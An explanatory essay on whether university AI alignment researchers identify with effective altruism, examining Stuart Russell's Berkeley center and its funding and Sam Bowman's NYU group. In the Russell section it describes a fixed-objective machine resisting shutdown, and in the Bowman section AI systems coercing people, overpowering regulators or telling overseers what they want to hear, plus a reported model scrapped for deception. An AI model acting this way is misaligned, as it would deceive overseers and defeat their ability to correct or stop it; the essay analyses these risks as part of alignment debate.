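# Do university AI alignment researchers accept being identified with effective altruism?

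## What the effective-altruist label means and why it is applied to university researchers

Effective altruism (EA) is a research project and social movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its donors have long funded work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, and part of that money goes to university researchers who study AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals and values their developers or users intend. Critics, journalists and some people inside the movement count these researchers as effective altruists. Most of the researchers have not said publicly whether they accept the label, and the few who have give different answers.

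People dispute the label because it affects whom readers believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's survival. The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" with an effective-altruist network behind him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A reader who accepts that reply can dismiss the warning without considering its merits. Coxon worked at a company, but the same reply would work as well against a professor. Sometimes, though, the label points to something readers ought to know. A lab that pays its students out of one donor's grants has a reason to keep sharing that donor's view of the field, and a professor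 who dismisses the label may also be dismissing that influence.

### The terms

William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, describes EA in *Defining Effective Altruism* as two projects. The first uses evidence and careful argument to find how to "maximize the good" with a fixed amount of money or time, and the second puts the findings into practice. He calls the definition non-normative, meaning that it contains no moral commands, so people can accept it without believing in a duty to give. But he tentatively takes "the good" to be well-being, with everyone's counting equally, so a person who thinks we owe more to our own families or countries can fairly say that she rejects EA's ethics.

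The name began as a word for a kind of person. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) describes an October 2011 email in which MacAskill told colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he had co-founded, that they needed a term for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". He thought the current term, "do-gooder", was bad. Since then, arguments about who is an effective altruist have shifted between discussing the project and discussing the person.

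The rationalists are a different group from effective altruists, though many people belong to both. The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and its founding interest is clear thinking, while EA's is doing good. Outsiders often merge the two. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known the rationalists for nearly twenty years, calls them the "EA formation" in *EA Safety* (2026). This shorthand obscures the case of someone who joins one community but not the other.

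Longtermism is the view that we should give heavy weight to how our actions affect people far in the future. The argument for it is mostly arithmetic. In Truthdig's 2023 public conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, cites an estimate of 10^58 possible future people, compared with 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty. If extinction would forfeit all of those future lives, cutting its risk by one part in 10^18 would save 10^40 lives in expectation, far more than any anti-poverty program could. Brian Berkey, a business-ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* that on this view global poverty becomes "a rounding error".

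Berkey has defended EA in print for years and gives the money he saves by living cheaply to GiveDirectly, a poverty charity. But he does not accept longtermism, and thinks there are strong arguments for improving existing lives rather than creating new ones. So people can accept EA's ethics without longtermism, and they can fear AI without accepting either, if they think it might kill people who are alive today.

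Existential risk, the term that connects longtermism to AI, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "AI safety" is a vaguer term. It broadly means the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, including through alignment, but people in this debate often use it to mean only work on catastrophic risk. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would agree, if asked, that the field covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI. That would include work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation, yet the same researchers often treat these topics as marginal. A professor may therefore say she works on "AI safety" without being worried about extinction, and even one who is worried may not be an effective altruist.

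### How effective altruism came to AI

The worry that machines could come to dominate people is much older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance came "nearer and nearer" as machines grew more efficient. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work there.

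The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the subject academically at Oxford. Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces his work from transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, to his coining of "existential risk" in 2002. In 2003 he argued on utilitarian grounds that reducing risks to humanity's expansion into space should be our top moral priority. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of non-aligned AI to a wide public.

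EA has a separate origin, usually traced to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, which compares a starving child abroad to a child drowning in front of you. Its first organizations, in the late 2000s, compared charities that handed out bed nets or deworming pills. The two groups came together partly through shared offices. Torres told Truthdig's audience that Bostrom's institute for years had the same offices as the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. According to 34th Street Magazine, the movement won over technology donors during the 2010s, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who put billions into the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the same years, many EA leaders adopted longtermism, and AI became their top priority.

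Universities were slow to take up alignment research. Besides Bostrom's group at Oxford, Berkeley had a center from 2016, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most computer scientists avoided the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that they viewed it with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, added a second large source of money, the FTX Future Fund, which ended when the exchange failed that November.

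The founding ideas of alignment research are older than EA, but EA donors created jobs for people to work on them. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that EA makes up a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety, in part because it arrived so early. It adds that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. For much of this period, a professor who wanted to work on the problem had few other funders to ask, so accepting EA money is weaker evidence of her views than it would be in a field with many funders.

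### Who applies the label, and on what grounds

The best-known academic critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR. She attacked EA's influence on AI research in a 2022 *Wired* essay and made her case at length in the 2023 conversation that Truthdig published.

Much of her criticism is about money and the power it brings. When she first heard of EA, more than ten years earlier, she could ignore it because the people who talked about saving the world from AI were fringe. By 2023, she said, they had a leading role in funding, and researchers had to accept the ideas or at least deal with the people who held them. She objects that the doctrine flatters donors by letting a billionaire treat racial discrimination in his own factory as minor compared with the fate of humanity, while companies exploit the workers who clean their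 training data. She also points to the ties between these people, who she said "all go to the same conferences" and belong to each other's movements.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, links the drive to build AGI to eugenics. They name Goertzel as the leading modern cosmist, which groups him with the effective altruists he accused of hacking the media.

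Gebru was more careful about individuals than the acronym suggests. She said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who now warn of catastrophe, had not belonged to the bundle, and she described a "merger" between their field and the people who did. This is a claim about influence, which does not require that a researcher has joined any of the movements.

Ahmed and colleagues make a more sociological version of the argument in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They hold that the people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked for evidence of this community in web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. On their account, people belong through what they do, so a professor who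 posts on those forums and cites those papers would belong at least partly, whatever she calls herself.

By late 2026 the label was also being used in political attacks. Emily Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that the Trump administration attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern. In October Justin Wang wrote in *INVESTIGATION* (2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, that "EA-affiliated researchers" had taken part in a planned effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Three weeks later Connor Williams made nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Both might be right about some effective altruists.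 Abi Olvera, who has been going to the movement's conferences since 2017, says in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, even some who work in AI safety, do not think AI will kill us all. If she is right, we cannot tell what a professor thinks should happen to AI from the EA label alone.

Defenders reply that these criticisms don't weaken the case for AI risk. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accuses Torres of treating everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism or settling space. Brennan adds that people in the field generally expect powerful AI well before 2100, and don't reshape their lives around one-in-a-billion chances multiplied by astronomical populations. In Brennan's view, the two camps disagree about a question of fact, and "the philosophy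 doesn't really enter into it." Someone who believes AI could drive us extinct in thirty years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

This seems right as an answer to the argument from origins. Wiener made his case in 1960 without longtermism, and who pays to publish an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. It is a weaker answer to Gebru's complaint about money, because communities also shape judgments of fact. Transformer cites a team of researchers who take the risk of scheming AI seriously but warn that the papers reporting it come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected AGI soon. If they are right, a professor's independence from the network matters even to readers who care only about the facts.

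### Five ties

The critics and defenders above are talking about at least five connections between a researcher and the movement, and a person can have any of them without the others. Professor Marsh, an invented example, runs an alignment lab at a state university, and a grant from Coefficient Giving pays three of her doctoral students. She thinks that we owe more to the people near us than to strangers, and that nobody has a duty to maximize anything.

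| Tie | What would show it | Professor Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the label | Her own words, with their date | No: she tells a reporter that she is not an effective altruist |
| Sharing the ethical doctrine | Her stated views on impartiality, maximizing or the far future | No |
| Taking the money | Grant records and acknowledgements | Yes |
| Belonging to the network | Events, co-authors, training programs, forums | Partly: she mentors in an EA-funded program but skips EA conferences |
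| Using the vocabulary | The wording of her papers and talks | Yes: she writes of "existential risk" |

A reporter and a philosopher can disagree about whether a university alignment researcher is an effective altruist without either getting a fact wrong, because they are asking different questions. The reporter wants to know whether a funder could sway her results. Her views on duty don't settle that, so the reporter looks at her funding and will be inclined to say yes. The philosopher wants to know whether she would sacrifice people alive today for people not yet born, but can't learn this from grant records, and so asks about her ethics and will say no.

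One anecdote suggests that people can study existential risk for a living and still detest effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge who said in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". This is weak evidence, because the colleague is anonymous and Torres is a fierce opponent of the movement.

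Vocabulary is probably the weakest of the five signs, because for a time using it helped people get funding, though some of those who learned it will have been sincere. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a forum post by an insider, says that in the FTX period getting a project funded basically required that you "had a pulse and sounded like an EA".

Disputes over the label go wrong when one side denies one kind of tie to effective altruism (EA) and the other side cites a different kind. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told *Wired* of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* countered that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of EA's most prominent philanthropies. The marriage is good evidence that she knows the movement well, but it doesn't show which label she accepts or what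 she believes.

### What public statements can and cannot settle

Only the researcher can say whether she accepts the label, so her public statements are the main evidence, though she makes them to an audience. Commenters on the EA Forum post *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* discussed their own reasons for avoiding the label. One wrote that people may call themselves merely "EA adjacent" with future jobs in mind, to persuade the person they are talking to, or because the movement has low status in some circles, and admitted that it can be hard to tell which motive is at work in one's own case. Another thought that people mostly want to look objective, since a declared supporter's judgment counts for less. A third agreed with many of the core principles but refused the name because outsiders would take it to mean someone who "reads a lot of blog posts and probably works in tech or finance".

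These comments come from a handful of forum readers, not a sample of professors, but they show that a denial can mean several things. Some denials also predate FTX's collapse. One commenter recalled that many people working in EA areas in Britain, including the commenter, did not call themselves effective altruists even before 2020.

The date of a statement also matters because the incentives changed. In early 2022, sounding close to EA could help a researcher win a grant, but by the autumn of 2026 it could draw an attack from the US government. A professor who said "I'm not really an EA" in both years may have said it in 2022 despite the possible benefit of sounding closer to EA, and in 2026 to avoid being attacked.

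Most university alignment researchers have said nothing on the record about being identified with effective altruism. Their silence doesn't show whether they accept the label, because a professor who dislikes the movement but needs its grants would likely stay silent, and so would one who gives it a tenth of her salary and considers that private.

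## Stuart Russell and the Berkeley center for human-compatible AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, seems never to have said publicly whether he is an effective altruist. Critics have reason to ask, because the research center he founded in 2016 has received about $17.7 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and two of the movement's founders appear in his footnotes. But he was worried about AI before the center received any of that money, and most of his argument doesn't depend on effective altruism.

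### How Russell came to worry

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's standard textbooks. Russell is a fellow of the Royal Society and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, according to his biography page at Cambridge's Bennett School.

The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the two authors raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2010 many people had begun to think that superhuman AI might turn out badly, though he describes them as "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers." By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He tried out this argument that November on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London, and made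 it the following April in the *Huffington Post* with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

Outsiders had been writing about the problem for years before Russell took it up, and he cites both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the book. By early 2014 he also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. People who studied existential risk probably influenced him, but that doesn't make him or them effective altruists, as Torres's anonymous colleague at the centre would have pointed out.

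### The argument in steps

Russell thinks his field defined intelligence wrongly. AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that it achieves its objectives, which people supply. An engineer tells the machine to win at chess or get to the airport, and the machine works out how. Russell calls this the standard model.

InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports, in Ukrainian, an October 2026 interview in which Russell said that the standard model worked well in laboratories. A machine acting in the wider world has many more ways to carry out an order badly than a robot confined to a laboratory, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally.

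He thinks it has already happened with social media. Developers gave the algorithms that select posts the objective of getting clicks. An algorithm can do that by showing people what they like, or by making their views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the results, which is a large claim to make in passing. He concedes in a note that a simple learning algorithm might not change people in this way unless its developers also test variants on users. Still, his example is closer to the present-day harms that concern Gebru than to the extinction scenarios she objects to.

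The stakes rise as machines become more capable. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. He and his colleagues model this as an "assistance game" between a person and a machine. Both score points according to the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know them and has to learn them from what the person says and does. CHAI (2022), the center's progress report, lists a proof that a machine solving such a game will allow people to switch it off.

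In an invented example, a machine is about to book its owner a hotel. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the booking is worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If it books without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the booking and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the idea, the −10 becomes 0, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action, the average of max(U, 0) is at least as high as both the average of U and 0, so the machine does at least as well by letting her control the switch.

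The example assumes that the owner knows what she wants and objects when she should. It also depends on the machine being unsure of her preferences. Once the machine is sure, it gains nothing by asking, so a machine that is confident but mistaken is as dangerous as one built on the standard model. Researchers at the center have worked on the first assumption by modeling people who are unsure of their own preferences or give unreliable feedback. By 2022 they had only begun to try assistance games with real people.

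### Where effective altruism comes in

| Step | Does it need an EA or longtermist premise? |
|---|---|
| AI developers build machines to pursue fixed objectives | No, it describes the field |
| People can't fully specify what they care about | No |
| A capable machine with the wrong objective could do great harm | No, but it needs a forecast of how capable machines will become |
| Machines should be unsure what people want, and learn it | No, though it assumes that machines should serve human preferences |
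| When people disagree, everyone's preferences should count equally | Partly: EA shares this premise with utilitarianism |
| The interests of people far in the future should weigh heavily | Yes, this is longtermism, and Russell leaves it open |

In public, Russell mostly sticks to the first four steps. In *Stuart Russell*, a short profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, he explains why he cares about existential safety. He writes that intelligence gives people power over other species and that we will eventually build systems more intelligent than we are, so we face the problem of keeping power over them forever. Someone who cared only about her own children could accept this whole argument.

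In his latest warning, in November 2026, Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. He said users could strip out the safeguards and make biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

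Russell gets closer to EA's ethics when he asks how a machine should serve more than one person. In *Human Compatible* he defends consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results, and calls it incoherent to object that following it would have bad results. He finds it plausible to give equal weight to everyone's preferences. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who proved from fairly weak assumptions that anyone acting on behalf of a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi also argued that an impartial agent should make the weights equal.

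Russell's view is close to MacAskill's impartial account of the good, except that Russell wants AI researchers to let people's own preferences decide what is good. He said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he knew of nobody in alignment who believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine.

Harsanyi's proof also has a gap, because it assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai found that when people's beliefs differ, the weight on each person's preferences has to change over time, in proportion to how well her beliefs match what happens. Russell admits that this sounds inegalitarian.

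Russell also describes a household robot that takes impartiality seriously. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Robbie's reasoning is roughly Singer's argument about famine. Russell calls this the Somalia problem and objects that nobody would buy such a robot, so Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet. Because that reason is commercial, we can't infer from it how much Russell thinks people owe to strangers. In the ERR interview he seemed to lean the other way, proposing that AI systems that lack information should put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's. The published summary is brief, though, and he may not have changed his mind.

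Russell commits himself to very little about future people. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is judged better than a smaller, happy one. He suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for comparing populations of different sizes. He writes that we should work harder on leaving Earth if we decide that larger populations are better and give real weight to people centuries from now, but he does not say that we should decide this. He cites work by MacAskill and Toby Ord, another of EA's founders, on moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right, but he doubts whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories at all. He has evidently read the movement's philosophers, and he disagrees with some of their views.

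### The 2014 conversation with GiveWell

In 2014, Russell spoke with GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists two other participants: Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. The notes are GiveWell's summary, so the wording is not Russell's.

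Russell expected AI to have large effects, probably good on balance, but thought the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Companies could earn billions from small improvements, and he compared the likely race to the one for nuclear weapons. He also said it was unclear how to write down a utility function for a machine without risking unacceptable decisions, an early form of his later argument.

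In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in AI had no interest in the long-term effects of success. He said some still did not take the subject seriously, because for years it had been a topic for science fiction and for a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Others were defensive and took talk of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology. Russell thought they had the tradeoff wrong. Society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so reckless deployment would lose the benefits too.

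He thought the field most lacked a technical framework. He suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, then a few years of work to publish a framework and some results. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might pay for a full program.

In these notes he bases his case on economic incentives and the speed of recent progress. He doesn't appeal to future generations or to astronomical numbers of lives, although his audience might have welcomed it.

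### Who paid for the center

Most of the center's money ultimately came from outside government. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell thought the center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, so the grant, if spread evenly, would cover more than half of that.

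Russell also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA. But he had already committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding. It knew of no other funder likely to provide that soon. So the center probably would not have existed in 2016 without EA-linked money, although Russell's argument did not depend on that money.

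The funder backed the center because its staff thought Russell was more focused on the risks they cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew of. They also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make safety research an accepted part of machine learning. They were paying partly for Russell's academic respectability, which the movement lacked.

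Both sides were open about the funding. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced the exact amount of the grant on August 29. Two days later, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that the grant would be the center's primary funding. In his book, Russell thanks Open Philanthropy for funding the center "generously".

Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The largest grant was a five-year renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates to January 2021. Open Philanthropy lists it at $11,955,246, a figure it updated in April 2024. These two grants and the founding one total $17,710,796.

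That total leaves out money that reached the center indirectly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, received $705,000 for its work with the center, according to Open Philanthropy, and another $1,050,000 for the center's interns, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* reproduces the funder's description of the smallest grant, $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote Russell's book. This grant is perhaps the most awkward, because it means that an EA-linked funder paid to spread Russell's argument as well as to support his research.

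None of this shows that the money changed Russell's conclusions. He had stated the main ones by 2014, and the research topics in the founding grant are recognizably his own. It is harder to judge how the money affected the center's students, some of whom might have chosen another subject with a different funder.

### What Russell has said about the movement

*Human Compatible* has index entries for "altruism" and "altruistic AI" but none for effective altruism or longtermism. "Altruistic AI" refers to machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, so the term is unrelated to the movement. Russell gives the rationalists more attention. He discusses Scott Alexander's blog *Slate Star Codex* and, in a note, regrets that Yudkowsky's term "muddle", for the confusion in human preferences, never caught on.

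Russell has ties to effective altruists and has been willing to talk to them. In June 2020 he was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill's careers charity, and Ord read an early draft of Russell's book.

The movement also gained a good deal of respectability from Russell. Alexander, reviewing the book in *Book Review* (2020), called it "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Much of the criticism of EA's influence on AI research assumes that the influence ran the other way, with the movement giving respectable academics their ideas.

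In the October 2026 interview, Russell said he first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, a goal he considers unattainable. He was speaking after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed the model was deceptive. "I think it's about time," he said of the decision, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. That a textbook author was using "alignment" in 2014 and now wants to drop it is a reason to doubt that the word signals EA membership.

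Russell's 2026 interviews deal with machines, weapons and companies. He has apparently neither accepted nor rejected the effective-altruist label in them.

### Steinhardt and other colleagues

Steinhardt (2014) was more direct in *Another critique of effective altruism*, published on LessWrong on January 5, 2014, less than eight weeks before the GiveWell conversation. He complained that effective altruists favored safe, familiar options such as "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. He also thought they made overconfident claims without enough background research and relied too heavily on a few tools, especially numerical estimates, which led them to undervalue indirect effects that are hard to count.

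Steinhardt wrote this as someone inside the movement, asking what "we" should do to be taken seriously. He suggested, while admitting that it might be self-serving, that effective altruists were neglecting academic careers. He praised GiveWell's blog for avoiding some of the faults he described. In terms of the five ties, Steinhardt in 2014 belonged to the network and seems to have accepted the label, but he disputed how the movement reasoned. We can't infer his current views from an essay he wrote as a student. He later became a professor at Berkeley, where he co-supervised Dan Hendrycks's doctorate.

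His essay is also weak evidence about the center, which didn't exist until two years later. It does show that a researcher could take part in the movement's early work on AI while thinking much of its reasoning was shallow. Critics can easily miss this when they describe a single community with a single outlook.

Three others who helped develop the center's ideas seem to have made no comparable statement. Anca Dragan was a co-investigator on the founding grant. Critch worked with Russell on the extension of Harsanyi's theorem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell also thanks in his book, went on to lead the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years to support the group.

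## Sam Bowman at New York University: sharing the giving, denying the parentage

Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, has publicly addressed whether he identifies with effective altruism, which Russell seems not to have done. He founded the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022, and in his founding statement on NYU's website he imagined a suspicious reader asking whether he was really just talking about effective altruism. He answered, "a little, but not really." His ties to the movement are much closer than that answer suggests. He tells visitors to his homepage to join an EA giving pledge, he has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and he apparently called himself an EA in a forum comment. But he denies that his worries about AI depend on any of this.

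He probably wrote the statement shortly before FTX failed in November 2022. He mentions a sabbatical at Anthropic, which began that summer, and plans to hire doctoral students in the "upcoming application cycle", which at American universities mostly closes in December. He also tells doubters to spend ten minutes in OpenAI's developer sandbox. Had he been writing a few months later, he would surely have sent them to ChatGPT, which was released on November 30. He could have written the statement just after FTX collapsed, but he doesn't mention the collapse. If he did write it before then, he wasn't trying to distance himself from the scandal.

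### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Bowman's argument starts with his own field. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he helped build a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs to test whether a program could tell if one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. He later told his former supervisor Chris Potts, in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023), that neural networks at first only matched older methods on it, then reached roughly human accuracy. Generalizing from this kind of experience, he writes in the founding statement that by 2022 programs had beaten most of the tests that language researchers respected in 2018 or 2019, and that the pace had shocked both him and professional forecasters.

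He also thought much of the progress was accidental. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at learning a task from a few examples and at reasoning in written steps, though its developers had designed it for neither. He expected companies to keep building larger models because these would probably have valuable new abilities, even if the companies couldn't predict which ones or what risks would come with them. He wrote that another decade or so of progress at this rate could plausibly bring human-like behavior in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning.

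Some of the dangers he then describes could arise even if AI systems do what they are told. If human-level systems were cheap, a government could assign the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence agent to every citizen, and the systems' owners could gain destabilizing amounts of wealth and power.

Others come from systems that write plans, carry them out and revise them as they go. If such a system's goal really is to maximize a product's profits, coercing customers and overpowering regulators helps achieve it. Training may not remove the problem. Developers who reward truthful answers hope the model will learn to tell the truth, but if it understands its situation well enough, it may learn to say whatever they believe, true or not.

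Bowman thinks these risks strictly require only that systems be competent enough and too opaque for people to reliably audit or supervise their reasoning. Both requirements are claims about technology, and almost everybody accepts the moral premise that tyranny and mass death are bad.

He had made a shorter version of the argument while still an assistant professor. In the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he predicted that people would keep putting AI systems into high-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that the systems were robust, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. Again, he didn't mention future generations or the duty to do the most good.

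### Where an idea came from and what supports it

In his reply about EA, Bowman says that Giving What We Can, an EA organization whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI. Through this he met people in the movement, who talked more than most about the long-term course of technology and put some of these ideas on his "radar". He adds that effective altruists have "no special claim" on these ideas and that people can reach the basic conclusions "from a bunch of angles".

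Bowman's account of his own history is easy to believe, since it wouldn't make a suspicious reader trust him more. It also means he might never have started the group without EA. Whether that should count against his argument is a separate question. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Suppose a neighbor who sells smoke alarms tells a homeowner that her wiring is dangerous. She calls an electrician, who opens the wall and finds a scorched cable. She checked only because of the neighbor's warning, but what he sells has no bearing on whether the cable is scorched. If nobody could open the wall, and the neighbor told her there was a one-in-ten chance of a fire, his trade would matter a great deal because she would have only his judgment to go on.

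Bowman's argument contains both kinds of claim. The fallen benchmarks are like the cable, since anyone can look at the scores. In 2022, the claim that capable systems will seek power was more like the estimate. Bowman conceded that the models of the time didn't understand their situation well enough to behave this way, and that this made the risk harder to study. Readers therefore had to rely on the judgment of the people who had thought about it most, many of whom were effective altruists. Readers now have more evidence they can weigh without trusting any effective altruist, including OpenAI's decision in 2026 to scrap a model that tests had shown to be deceptive.

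The origin of an idea can also matter because it affects which arguments a person hears. Someone who learns about AI risk from people already worried about it will hear their best arguments and perhaps only a few of the replies. Bowman was better protected from this than most, because he spent his working life among language researchers who didn't share the worry. But it isn't clear how much they could have told him about what was wrong with the arguments, because when he discussed the subject at conferences, he got the impression that a large majority of active researchers didn't know the arguments at all.

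Bowman's claim about "a bunch of angles" is the weakest part of his reply. Agreement is good evidence for a conclusion when people reached it separately, but much weaker evidence when they all read the same book. Bowman cites Russell's comparison of humanity's future position to that of chimpanzees today, but Russell reached his view only partly independently, since he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Wiener's 1960 warning is a better example of independent reasoning, and Bowman's own experience with benchmarks is also a reasonable one.

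So Bowman's debt to effective altruists doesn't weaken his argument, but it does make their agreement with him less impressive.

### The guide to neighboring communities

In September 2022, before FTX failed, Bowman published *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a guide for AI researchers who were new to the field and puzzled by the people in it. It has separate entries for AI safety and for other communities, including EA, longtermism, the rationalists and AI ethics, with a short account of how each community is connected to AI safety.

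Bowman says EA is connected to AI work because of its priorities. Effective altruists look for problems that others neglect, and global catastrophes are often neglected, so the movement has directed a lot of attention to AI, and sympathetic people with strong computer-science skills tend to end up working on it. The rationalists' connection is more historical. He points to Yudkowsky's early writing and to an early rationalist organization whose workshops pushed participants hard to work on AI risk.

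Bowman describes AI ethics as the effort to reduce the harms of present and near-future AI and share its benefits broadly. He thinks only a "small but non-trivial minority" of its questions overlap with those of AI safety, and he attributes the tension between the fields partly to strategy. People in AI ethics tend to be openly left-wing and hostile to big technology companies. People in AI safety try to avoid contentious politics, because a law in America or Europe won't stop a dangerous lab elsewhere and may hold back the most careful labs. They have been drawn into politics anyway, through the Trump administration's attacks on EA.

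Bowman writes that longtermism is "not related in any deep way" to AI safety, though it is disproportionately common among people who work on it. This is his most surprising entry, because critics often treat longtermism as the foundation of the field. Under typical assumptions about AI risk, a catastrophe would affect a huge number of people alive now, so it matters under almost any reasonable ethical view.

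The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Bowman reports a consensus within the field that these risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, and that the chance of a global catastrophe is above 10 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is 800 million, which is alarming even without counting future people. But if the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, fewer than malaria kills in a typical week. Someone who believed the lower figure would probably need longtermism to justify putting AI ahead of bed nets.

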